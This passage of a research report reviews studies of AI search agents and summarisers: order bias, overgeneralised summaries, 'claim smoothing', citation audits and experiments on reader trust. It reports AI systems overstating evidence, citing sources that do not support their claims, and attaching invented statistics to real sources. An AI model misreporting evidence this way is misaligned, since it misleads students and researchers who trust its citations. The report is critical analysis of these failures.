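The larger figures are less impressive than they look. For the public agent, the prediction alone, which uses nothing the agent read, cuts the error by 58%, and weighting the documents adds only about two percentage points. The plain average was also easy to beat because it came from two documents. It pointed in the wrong direction 49% of the time (counting "neutral" as a direction), and CESS was still wrong 31% of the time.

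The medical result is smaller but more convincing, because there CESS does better than both the prediction and the documents read. But the full correction on its own did slightly worse than no correction. Much of the benefit could come from pulling an erratic estimate towards a steady one, which any method can do. Xiao and colleagues checked this by comparing CESS with a simpler method of that kind in 28 settings. When the two were equally accurate, CESS was less sensitive to order in 10 settings, and the other 18 showed no clear difference. When they were equally sensitive to order, CESS was more accurate in 3 settings and less accurate in 10.

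The case for this correction is therefore modest. The measurements of the problem are more useful, and they don't depend on whether CESS works. On the medical questions, reversing the order of the same studies moved the average of what the agents read by about 0.24 points. Reading more helps, but slowly; in a longer test on debatable claims, the error of the plain average fell from 0.84 after one round to 0.50 after four and 0.41 after ten.

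### What the experiments leave out

Xiao and colleagues sorted the documents by the findings each reported, which no ordinary search engine sets out to do, so their figures come from a stress test. Real rankings could still favour one side indirectly. For instance, if studies with positive results attract more citations, a tool that ranks partly by citation count will tend to return them first. The experiments don't measure how large such effects are in practice.

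The candidate pools were also fixed, so the pool average represents the literature only as well as the pool does. A search agent on the open web can have the problem Lau and Golder measured too, if studies that would change the answer never enter its pool. The agent's reading could then match the pool perfectly and still misrepresent the literature.

Every document in a pool has equal weight, so a trial with 10,000 pupils would count no more than one with 40. A good systematic review would give the larger trial much more influence. The medical scores also record only whether an outcome went up or down, not how large the effect was or whether it was good for patients. An agent that skipped four weak studies and read the one strong trial would look biased on this measure, even though it might have reached the best conclusion.

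The language models were small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might deliberately look for opposing evidence. A much stronger model still missed about half of the credited papers in ScholarCatalyst, which is some reason for caution, but that benchmark didn't test whether agents balance supporting and opposing studies.

Most importantly for the question of over-reliance, the experiments had no human readers, and the "conclusion" was an average calculated from the documents rather than the text of a report. An agent that reads three supporting studies and one opposing study might write that the evidence is mixed. A reader might notice that a report cites only four studies and trust it less.

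### Would a human searcher do any better?

The same arithmetic applies to people. A student who opens the first four results on Google Scholar also relies on someone else's ranking, and may choose the next search terms after reading the first abstract. The first-year students Tay described, who settled on an argument and then looked for papers to support it, would probably read a more one-sided selection than an agent would.

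Experts don't find everything either. In ScholarCatalyst, 43.6% of the papers that scientists judged helpful for the narrower questions were not cited in their own finished papers. The scientists knew some of these and had no reason to cite them, but they hadn't come across others during the project. Nearly half of all the credited papers came from outside the project's subject area.

Systematic reviewers deal with this problem by fixing the query in advance and screening everything it returns, which in Lau and Golder's four reviews meant between 347 and 6,308 records. This is slow, but it keeps the first study they read from changing which others they look at, and it protects against stopping early. It probably explains much of the gap between 94.5% and 39.5%. Elicit's review mode also screens a fixed list, so early results should steer it less than they steer an agent that keeps rewriting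 its queries. Its main weakness in that test was the list it screened.

None of these studies compares an agent with a person searching quickly, as most users would. Xiao and colleagues' set-up could be adapted to do this. Students and agents would search the same pools, with half of each group seeing supporting studies first and the other half seeing opposing studies first. Researchers would then compare how much the order changed each group's conclusions. The order might well influence the students as much as the agents.

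Someone who receives an agent's report may not know how many papers the agent read, as they would if they had opened the papers themselves. If they ran the same search again, they might notice that it returned different papers, as Leon and Kudelka did, but few people have a reason to repeat a search when the first answer looks complete.

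## How AI summaries change research findings and how readers judge them

Even when a search finds the right papers, a summary can misreport their findings. A language model can reword a true statement about the people in one study as a statement about people in general. A reader who looks up the citation then finds a real paper on the right subject with a similar-sounding result.

### From the people in a study to people in general

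Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often AI summaries overgeneralize research findings. They had ten language models summarize texts from leading science and medical journals, then compared the 4,900 summaries (4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles) with the originals.

In one abstract about women who had had diabetes during pregnancy, "each additional optimal modifiable factor was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of developing type 2 diabetes later. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, this became "every additional healthy lifestyle choice significantly lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes". The change from past to present tense extends the finding from the women in the study to every woman with the same history. The summary also turned an association into a cause. Women with healthier habits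 may also differ in income or medical care, so the habits may not explain the whole difference in risk. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't count causal wording as a separate category, but "lowers" might mislead a reader more than the change of tense.

They counted a text as generalised if it gave results in the present tense, described a whole category without a quantity, or recommended an action. Suppose pupils at four schools slept half an hour longer after their schools began starting later. "Later start times help teenagers sleep" and "Schools should start later" would both generalise that result.

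Some of these changes are harmless. Scientists themselves drew a generalised conclusion in 54% of the 200 original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a summary went further than its original, not whether the evidence justified the broader claim. They also counted hedged sentences, such as "the results suggest that coffee does not...", as generalisations. Their figures therefore measure how often models broaden the wording, which happens more often than readers are misled.

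A comparison with human writers makes the result harder to dismiss. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries from versions of GPT-4 and from DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely to generalise than the articles, but the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries as for the experts'. If 30% of the experts' summaries had generalised, this odds ratio would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries did, which is just over twice as many, not five times. Specialists writing for doctors also set a high standard, and university press officers might have done no better than the models.

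### Asking for accuracy

When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion almost doubled. The table shows the share of summaries with such a conclusion for 100 medical abstracts, only 20 of which had one themselves.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
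| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Only Claude improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that a warning about inaccuracy might backfire, like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. The models' "temperature" setting controls how random their wording is, and lowering it to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change this setting.

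### Newer models and search agents

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and each had only one text to summarise. Search agents have to combine many papers that may disagree. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven newer systems on four sets of research questions. It uses "smoothing" to mean drawing conclusions that are more decisive than the cited documents justify.

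In their method, a language model first picks out a report's main conclusions. One program then searches the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model groups the evidence by topic, such as speed. Finally, a model compares each conclusion with all this evidence and scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means that the report materially overstates the evidence.

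| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more, across the four question sets |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Two open research agents | 55–73% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Claude models' summaries stayed closest to the originals in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, but here both GPT models did clearly better than both Claude models. A model's performance on single abstracts is evidently a poor predictor of its performance on a set of conflicting papers.

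Combining papers also creates a kind of error that can't occur in a summary of one paper. One report concluded that three techniques for making AI models run faster would, together, keep very large models fast. The sources showed that each technique could help in some settings, but nobody had tested the combination. A reader who checked each citation would find support for what the report said about each technique, but not for its conclusion. Questions about which of two approaches is more promising also tended to produce overstated answers, perhaps because the wording implies that one of them is.

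The percentages are less exact than they look. Two people scored 73 of the claims without knowing which system had produced them. The judge's score was within a point of the first person's for 93% of claims, but that person agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags for material overstatement. The two people also often disagreed with each other. The scores are probably better for comparing systems than for estimating how many conclusions an expert would reject.

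One likely cause is that the agents hardly read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which is shorter than most abstracts. A paper's limitations usually appear well after the abstract.

Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited, or instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. These are the shares of overstated conclusions on one set of 61 questions:

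| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, as before | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Asking the models to be careful didn't make the summaries worse, unlike in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The better result could be due to the newer models or to the different request, since Peters and Chin-Yee had warned against inaccuracy in general. The instructions worked best when the model also had the text it needed to follow them. Students therefore have good reason to upload whole papers and ask for qualified conclusions, although this can't make up for papers that the search never found.

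### An AI synthesis against a complete review

A report can match its sources closely and still describe a field poorly. Judging that requires knowledge of the whole literature. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had an unusually good test case for *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* because Schultz had led a published review of all 102 articles its systematic search had found on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The reviewers had classified 18 of the articles as substantial discussions of the plume and the other 84 as passing mentions.

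In a separate search test, the best of five AI tools found only 42 of these articles without a university login. For the synthesis, the researchers avoided that problem by giving PDFs of all 102 to three tools: Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM. Each tool covered ten set themes, such as where the air comes from and what researchers disagree about. Schultz and a second storm expert, who had not worked on the original review, rated the results on five criteria without knowing which tool had written each one. The table shows their ratings on two of these criteria, from 1 to 5.

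| Tool | Truthfulness: Schultz | Insight: Schultz | Truthfulness: second expert | Insight: second expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Both experts rated all three texts higher for truthfulness than for insight, though Schultz rated Claude's text almost equally on both. But the experts gave the same rating only 24% of the time, and Schultz ranked Claude's text first while the second expert slightly preferred Codex's. The prompt probably lowered the insight scores, because it contained strict rules against unsupported statements and no request for interpretation.

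All three tools overstated how far researchers agree, even though the prompt told them not to describe anything as a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one. NotebookLM's text referred to "absolute consensus". In a related task, the tools classified the articles and correctly identified all 18 substantial ones, but they also put many of the passing mentions in that group, from 40% for Claude to 79% for Codex. A newcomer relying on that classification would think that researchers had studied the plume in far more depth than they have.

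One synthesis described the plume as warm, moist air, although the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. The synthesis repeated an error from several later articles in the collection, so a student who checked a source might have found the same wrong description there. None of the three texts mentioned that Spain lies on the air's path from Africa, a fact central to the debate about where the plume comes from. NotebookLM's synthesis also attributed a quotation to a published article when it came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

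Experts caught these errors because they already knew the subject. The test is a weak guide to other fields because it covers only one topic, with one run per tool and two judges. Still, Codex and Claude both proposed ideas for future research close to those in the human review, and all but a few of the quotations in the databases they built with NotebookLM were word for word. Reading 102 papers takes a person weeks, so a mostly accurate draft is worth having if someone who knows the field checks it.

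### Do readers notice the broader wording?

A change of tense matters only if readers interpret the new sentence differently. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people 18 research conclusions. Each appeared as a general claim ("statins reduce the risk..."), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people.

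Across all participants and two chatbots that answered the same questions, general claims scored 0.36 points higher than past-tense ones. People with at most an undergraduate degree interpreted the general claims more broadly than psychologists (by 0.32 points) and biomedical researchers (by 0.48) did, and also found them more credible. These differences are modest but unhelpful, because AI summaries tend to contain general claims and novices read more into them.

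Careful wording is also only a partial solution. Switching to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than the less educated group's. Trained readers seem to take the tense as a signal about how widely a finding applies, but students may not.

The chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated the general claims as even more widely applicable than the less educated readers did. When asked how best to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare general claim 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people. Most people (64%) preferred "this study suggests". Participants found past-tense claims slightly more credible than general ones, so a summariser could use them without losing its readers' trust. But Peters and colleagues tested single sentences with no details of the study, and a full summary might give readers other clues about scope.

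### Can readers tell that AI wrote it?

If AI summaries read differently from human ones, their style might make readers more cautious. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM or Human?* with 69 people who had some expertise in machine learning, most of whom held or were working towards a doctorate. The participants read abstracts of machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release. Each abstract had three versions: the original, one written from the full paper by a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the original edited by the same model.

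About half of the participants had to guess where each abstract came from. They were right about 35 of 98 abstracts (36%), while guessing at random among the three options would give 33%. They judged 20 of the 33 fully generated abstracts to be purely human work, but only 14 of the 32 that people had written without AI. They cited clear writing, missing numbers and awkward phrasing as reasons, and each of these misled some of them. They still reported moderate confidence.

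The other participants knew the source of every abstract. Everyone rated several statements about trust, which the researchers combined into a score from −2 to +2:

| Abstract | Trust when readers had to guess | Trust when readers knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues suggest that disclosure raised trust even in the fully generated abstracts. The figures don't support this, because 0.51 and 0.54 are practically the same. Only the second differs significantly from zero, but that isn't evidence that the two differ from each other. Disclosure may have raised trust in the other two kinds of abstract, where the increases were much larger.

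They also conclude that readers rate edited abstracts more favourably than the other two kinds, which evidently overstates their findings. Readers who knew the sources tended to pick the edited version when they saw all three. But on the rating scales, it came first only for trust and clarity, tied with the human version on two other measures, and came last for conciseness. When readers had to guess the sources, it had the lowest trust score of all.

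Expert readers found no reliable sign in the prose that software had written it, and readers trusted the generated abstracts about as much whether or not they knew their origin. These findings matter more than whether readers could detect AI text, because people who use an AI research summariser already know that software wrote it. This trust is hard to call over-reliance, because the researchers didn't check the abstracts for errors or ask readers to act on them, and some of it may have been deserved.

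### Summaries above a list of search results

The experiments with Google and ChatGPT suggested that people who get a summary lose interest in the sources. Academic search engines could have the same problem if they put an AI summary at the top of the page. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested such a summary in a search engine for the social sciences that covers about 250,000 publications and 7,500 datasets. A language model summarised the top five results in a paragraph of up to five sentences, with a numbered link to each result. The model used only titles, abstracts and keywords.

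The researchers first checked summaries for ten queries against that information. With GPT-4o mini, five of the ten were fully correct, four were partly correct and one was incorrect. With Llama 4 Scout, only two were fully correct and the other eight partly so. The researchers sorted the errors into six types and proposed safeguards:

| Type of error | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Scout | Proposed safeguard |
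|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate or unsupported description | 3 | 3 | None aimed at it directly |
| Guess about how a result relates to the query | 3 | 0 | Stricter instructions |
| Missing result | 2 | 0 | Automatic check that all five appear |
| Wrong or invented study number | 0 | 4 | Database lookup |
| Formatting or language problem | 0 | 2 | Fixed template and examples |
| Unrelated studies grouped together | 0 | 2 | Stricter instructions |

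A fifth safeguard is a second language model that checks study numbers and looks for missing results before the summary appears. These safeguards are sensible and mostly easy to add, but they work best on errors a program can recognise. The only type of error both models made was describing a study inaccurately, which is much harder to catch. Stricter instructions may not help much, because the original prompt had already forbidden interpretation and outside knowledge. Schott and colleagues didn't test any of the safeguards.

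Thirty people, 20 students and 10 social scientists, then searched for publications and data in two ten-minute sessions, one with GPT-4o mini's summaries and one without. They reported slightly less work and slightly more satisfaction, usefulness and confidence with the summaries, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Fifteen preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the one without, and seven had no preference.

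The page showed the first four lines of each summary, about half of it, and users could click to see the rest. They did this 0.97 times per session on average and typically entered about five queries, so they expanded fewer than one summary in five. They still opened search results when they had summaries, 3.83 per session compared with 4.67 without. The difference was not statistically significant.

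This is evidence that summaries don't always displace reading. In the Google and ChatGPT experiments, participants wanted advice to pass on to a friend, and a summary could supply it. In this study, participants had to collect sources, which a short paragraph about five results couldn't do for them. The full list of results remained below the summary, with a preview of each abstract. One participant who liked the summaries called them "a starting point" but said they hadn't reduced the work. A tool that gives students several pages of finished prose might affect them very differently.

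But the study is far too small to show that the summaries had no effect on reading. Schott and colleagues give no confidence interval for the number of results opened. If each person's counts with and without summaries correlate moderately (0.5), a rough 95% interval runs from 2.2 fewer results with summaries to 0.6 more. The summaries might have cut the number almost in half or increased it a little. Participants opened fewer results with summaries on subjects they already knew (3.86 against 5.81), but slightly more on subjects the researchers had set (3.81 against 3.36). With about 15 people in each of these groups, both differences could be due to chance.

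Participants may also not have read the results they opened, and they may have read summaries they left folded, since four lines were visible without clicking. A short summary was enough to change attitudes in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Schott and colleagues didn't measure what participants believed about the literature afterwards, or whether they accepted any of the summaries' mistakes. Even to establish whether people open fewer results, researchers would need a much larger group. Under the same assumption about correlation, it would take about 160 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in this sample.

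## Why citations raise trust even when they are wrong

Readers seem to open few of the sources that an AI summary cites. They often treat a citation as just a sign that somebody could check the claim. Auditors can measure citation support, meaning how often the cited source supports the sentence, and experimenters can measure how much readers trust a citation when the source doesn't support the sentence.

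### How auditors check citations

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine AI search engines and search agents. Of these questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public debates, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results apply to the products as of 27 August 2025, which the companies have since changed.

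The audit begins with a language model, GPT-5, splitting each answer into statements and marking the ones relevant to the question. A program then fetches the full text of every source on the answer's list. Next, the auditors build two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid records which sources each statement cites. The other records which sources support it, whether or not the statement cites them. This table combines both grids for an invented answer about school start times:

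| Statement | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils sleep longer | Cited, supports | – | Supports, not cited |
| Exam results improve | – | Cited, doesn't support | Supports, not cited |
| Absences fall | Cited, supports | – | – |
| Bus costs rise | – | – | Cited, doesn't support |

Citation accuracy is the share of citations that point to a supporting source:

$$\text{citation accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}$$

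Here $C_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$, and $F_{ij}$ is 1 if source $j$ supports statement $i$; each is 0 otherwise. Two of the four citations in the example are accurate, so the score is 50%. Only the statement about buses counts as unsupported (25%), because no source on the list supports it. The statement about exam results has the wrong citation, but source C supports it. A reader who opened only source B might reject a claim that the evidence supports.

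These are the audit's figures for the five search agents and for GPT-5's ordinary web search:

| System, August 2025 | One-sided answers to debate questions | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
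| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% |

Depending on the system, between 21% and 69% of citations pointed to a source that didn't support the statement. (Gemini's accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text.) The other three AI search engines had citation accuracy between 40% and 68%.

The figures for unsupported statements are harder to believe. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, of which three or four would be accurate at the reported rate of 58%. But the audit marked only about seven statements per report as relevant and found support for 2.5% of those, or roughly one statement in every six reports. Nearly all the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements marked as irrelevant, a label the researchers intended mainly for filler such as "That's a great question!" For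 GPT-5 Deep Research, the shares of relevant statements, supported statements and necessary sources were all exactly 87.5%, which would be an unlikely coincidence. The table may contain mistakes, so it would be unwise to rank the products by their figures for unsupported statements.

GPT-5 also made most of the judgements, including about 80,000 on whether a source supports a statement. People repeated 100 of these, and their answers correlated with GPT-5's at 0.62. If the source supported the statement in about half of these cases, people and GPT-5 agreed about 81% of the time. GPT-5 was therefore a moderately reliable judge, and it had written some of the reports it judged.

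The one-sidedness figures depend heavily on the questions. An answer counts as one-sided only if it contains no opposing statement. But one question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a person who took it literally would also give reasons on only one side. Students such as Tay's first-years may ask leading questions too, and the selection they get can be skewed even when the citations are accurate. Tone is little help in noticing the skew, since at most 20% of the search agents' answers were both one-sided and strongly confident.

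### Working links to pages on the right topic

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) later found similar problems in newer models. It tested 14 models on 130 research questions and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. For GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of the pages were on topic, but only 48% of the claims had support. Among the 11 commercial models, support ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

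These figures imply that at least 88% of GPT-5.4's unsupported claims linked to a page on the right topic, which helps explain why a quick check can mislead. Someone who clicks a link, sees a genuine page about school start times and goes back to the summary has learned very little about the claim, but may well trust it more.

Cited sources supported fewer of the models' claims when the models could search for longer. When Onweller and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 at most two tool calls (such as searches), the sources supported 79% of its cited claims. With a limit of 150, they supported only 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a report based on a long search would have looked just as well sourced. The researchers suggest that the models had too much information to keep track of, but they tested only two models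 and didn't isolate the cause.

The audit's rules are strict, so a claim it marks "unsupported" isn't necessarily false. A claim fails if the source doesn't mention it or if the judge, again a language model, gives an uncertain verdict. The audit also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which a human writer may not have intended.

### Where citation errors arise inside search agents

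A search agent can lose a citation or separate it from its claim whenever one of its components passes text to another. In a typical design, one component summarises the pages that a search finds, a second writes notes from the summaries, and a third, called the orchestrator, assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three such systems, the top three on a leaderboard of open-source search agents in May 2026.

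They compared sentences with the material the component had received. A component can invent something, rely on material that had no citation, leave out the citation, or cite too few of the sources it used. Suppose the notes say that pupils slept longer, citing source A, and missed fewer lessons, citing source B. If the orchestrator merges these findings into one sentence and cites only A, the sentence matches the notes, but a reader who opens A won't find the result about lessons.

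| System | Sentences that their citations supported | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most errors were faulty citations for claims that matched the component's input. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which are useless to a reader. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source. A reader who finds a bad citation can't tell from the report which kind of error it is, although a claim with the wrong citation may need a better reference, while a sentence with an invented statistic may need to be deleted.

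The share of errors attributed to the orchestrator is probably too high. The tracing method starts at the final report and stops at the first component with an error of its own, so if a note was wrong and the orchestrator then also dropped a citation, the error is attributed only to the orchestrator. In AI-Q, the note-writing component made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. The tracing method also matched human judgements on only 76% of 50 sentences.

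The most reliable material in AI-Q was text copied from single documents, which had mistakes in 3.8% of cases. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator these excerpts in place of the notes, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked equally well. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. With either change, about three in ten sentences still lacked proper support.

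### Do readers trust bad references?

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, studied readers' trust in AI search answers with 4,927 US adults in spring 2024. They saved Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Everyone read the same text, but with labels and features that varied across six randomly assigned groups. One group saw plain text labelled as AI-generated. Another saw the text in the format of an ordinary Google result, with a note that AI had not written it. The other four groups saw the AI label and one added feature each, which was either references, coloured highlighting, an explanation of how the system works, or a line stating what share of users had found the information helpful.

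Participants rated on seven-point scales how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score (reversing the one for bias). Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The table gives the differences from the plain AI text, in points:

| Version of the answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
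|---|---|---|
| References | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| Highlighting | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Explanation of the system | −0.011 | +0.011 |
| User feedback | +0.018 | +0.022 |
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.043 | +0.141 |

These effects are small. Trust scores had a standard deviation of roughly 1.25 points, so references raised trust by about 0.07 standard deviations. The effects are also less certain than they appear in the main analysis, which treats each person's nine ratings as though they came from nine people. Li and Aral also ran a more robust test, randomly reassigning people to groups 500 times to see how often chance produced effects this large. The effect of references on trust remained statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the result implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.17 points.

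Within the reference group, each person saw some answers with a bad reference and some without. A bad reference lowered trust by 0.021 points, with a standard error of 0.014, so the experiment detected no real difference. From this, the paper concludes that references raise trust even when they are invented or broken.

That conclusion goes a little too far. The researchers replaced only one reference per answer, using a broken link for five questions and an irrelevant page for two. They left the other two questions out of this comparison because Google's answers to them were already faulty (the one on fighting inflation included measures against deflation). The experiment shows that one bad link barely reduced trust in an answer, but it didn't test whether people would trust a list of entirely invented references as much as a genuine one.

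Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, came closer to testing that. Their 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some people saw citations to web pages that matched the answer, and others saw citations to random pages from earlier participants' questions. Matching citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. In their abstract, the researchers call the increase significant even for random citations, but they don't report a direct test of that smaller gain.

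The results of the two experiments can both be right. Ding and colleagues made every citation random for the people in that group, and anyone who hovered over one saw an address that might have nothing to do with the question. In Li and Aral's experiment, a broken link appeared among good ones and looked fine until somebody clicked it. Wrong citations evidently raise trust less when they are conspicuously wrong. Those in the audits mostly have working links to relevant pages, which makes the errors harder to notice, so they may raise trust more.

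### References also made people click more

In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw references spent 5.9 seconds longer on each answer, from a baseline of roughly 50 seconds, and clicked 0.33 more times, so the references didn't simply make them complacent. The click count includes all clicks on the page, including those for the ratings. But even if all the extra clicks were on references, people opened only about one for every three answers, so most of the bad links probably went unopened.

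Checking was also rare in the chatbot experiment. Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a citation as a check, and people did this for 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but the experiment can't show whether doubt led them to check or what they saw caused the doubt. Those who hovered over a random citation didn't trust later answers noticeably less.

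Checking even a few citations can be worthwhile. If half of the 40 citations in a report fail and a student reads four of the sources, chosen at random, there is about a 5% chance that all four will support the claims they are cited for. The student won't find most of the errors but will probably learn that the report has a problem. This works only if the student reads enough of each source to see whether it supports the claim, which might be quicker if the tool displayed the relevant passage.

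Participants were less willing to share text labelled as AI than the same text presented as an ordinary search result, by 0.141 points. They also trusted it slightly less, by 0.043 points, but that difference was not statistically significant in the more robust test (p = 0.27). The layout changed along with the label, so the label may not explain all of the difference in sharing. Adding references to AI text raised trust about twice as much as presenting it as an ordinary search result did. A student who is a little suspicious of AI might therefore trust an AI summary with references about as much as an ordinary search result.

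### Highlighting and explanations

Li and Aral tested two kinds of highlighting. Some answers had doubtful statements in orange, and others had doubtful statements in orange and well-supported ones in green. The paper concludes that highlighting lowers trust in both cases, even though the green marks signal high confidence. The supplement points to a different conclusion. The effect of −0.157 is an average over both kinds, and trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If each kind made up half of the answers, the effect $x$ of using both colours follows from

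$$\frac{x+(x-0.338)}{2}=-0.157,\qquad x\approx+0.01$$

Using both colours therefore had almost no effect on trust compared with plain text. Orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points, the largest effect of any feature in the experiment. An uneven split would change these numbers somewhat, but only a very uneven one could change the conclusion.

Lower trust was a reasonable response to the orange marks, not a bias against AI. The researchers had chosen those statements by hand because they had found conflicting evidence online. They told participants that orange meant Google had found content that probably differed from the statement, or no relevant content. But the highlighting group spent about five seconds less on each answer than the plain-text group. They had no references to open, so they had no easy way to resolve the doubt the warning raised.

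The explanation, which the researchers adapted from Google's own description, covered the system's strengths and weaknesses. On average, it had no detectable effect on trust. That makes sense, because readers can't learn from a general description whether a particular answer is right. However, it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. The researchers compared many subgroups, so this may be a chance result, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes a paragraph of background will make newcomers more careful.

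The line stating what percentage of other users had found an answer helpful affected trust, even though the percentages were random. Answers with figures between 65% and 95% scored 0.213 points higher for trust than answers with figures between 5% and 35%.

### Fewer errors with almost the same trust

Li and Aral didn't ask participants which statements were true, so their results can't show whether any feature improved judgement. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), the product-comparison research mentioned earlier, did measure accuracy. Online workers decided which of two cars offered more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, with 90 people, the final comparison involved a car whose cargo space the AI tool tended to get wrong. On that task, 47% of the AI group chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary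 search, yet the two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool with or without highlighting. The tool marked a measurement in red if the language model had given that number a probability of 50% or less. One group saw only the red marks, and another also saw green marks on the more probable numbers. The last task was again one that the tool tended to get wrong.

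| Version | Correct on the hard task | Average reliability rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 26% | 4.1 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.8 |
| Red and green | 58% | 4.0 |

Highlighting at least doubled the share of correct decisions but barely changed the reliability ratings. Neither difference in ratings was statistically significant, although the one for red marks alone came close (p = 0.06). From a trust questionnaire alone, the feature would have appeared to do very little.

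Highlighting worked because it prompted people to search again, mainly on the hard task, where extra checking was needed. Among people with highlighting who began by asking the tool to compare both cars directly, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on an easy task, and 15 of 31 did so on the hard one. Of the 19 people without highlighting who began the same way, only two followed up on either task.

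The experiment made that checking unusually easy. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard task, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures. Even so, more than 40% of people with highlighting chose the wrong car. A student who asks a summariser to repeat a search may get the same mistake again, and would have to read the paper to find it.

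### When lower trust is an improvement

Lower trust helps if readers reject more wrong claims without rejecting many correct ones. Take the reader from the start of this report, who accepted 90 of a summary's 100 claims, 22 of them wrong. Suppose a warning makes the reader reject 15 more. If all 15 are wrong, accuracy rises sharply. If they are a random selection of the claims the reader had accepted, it falls:

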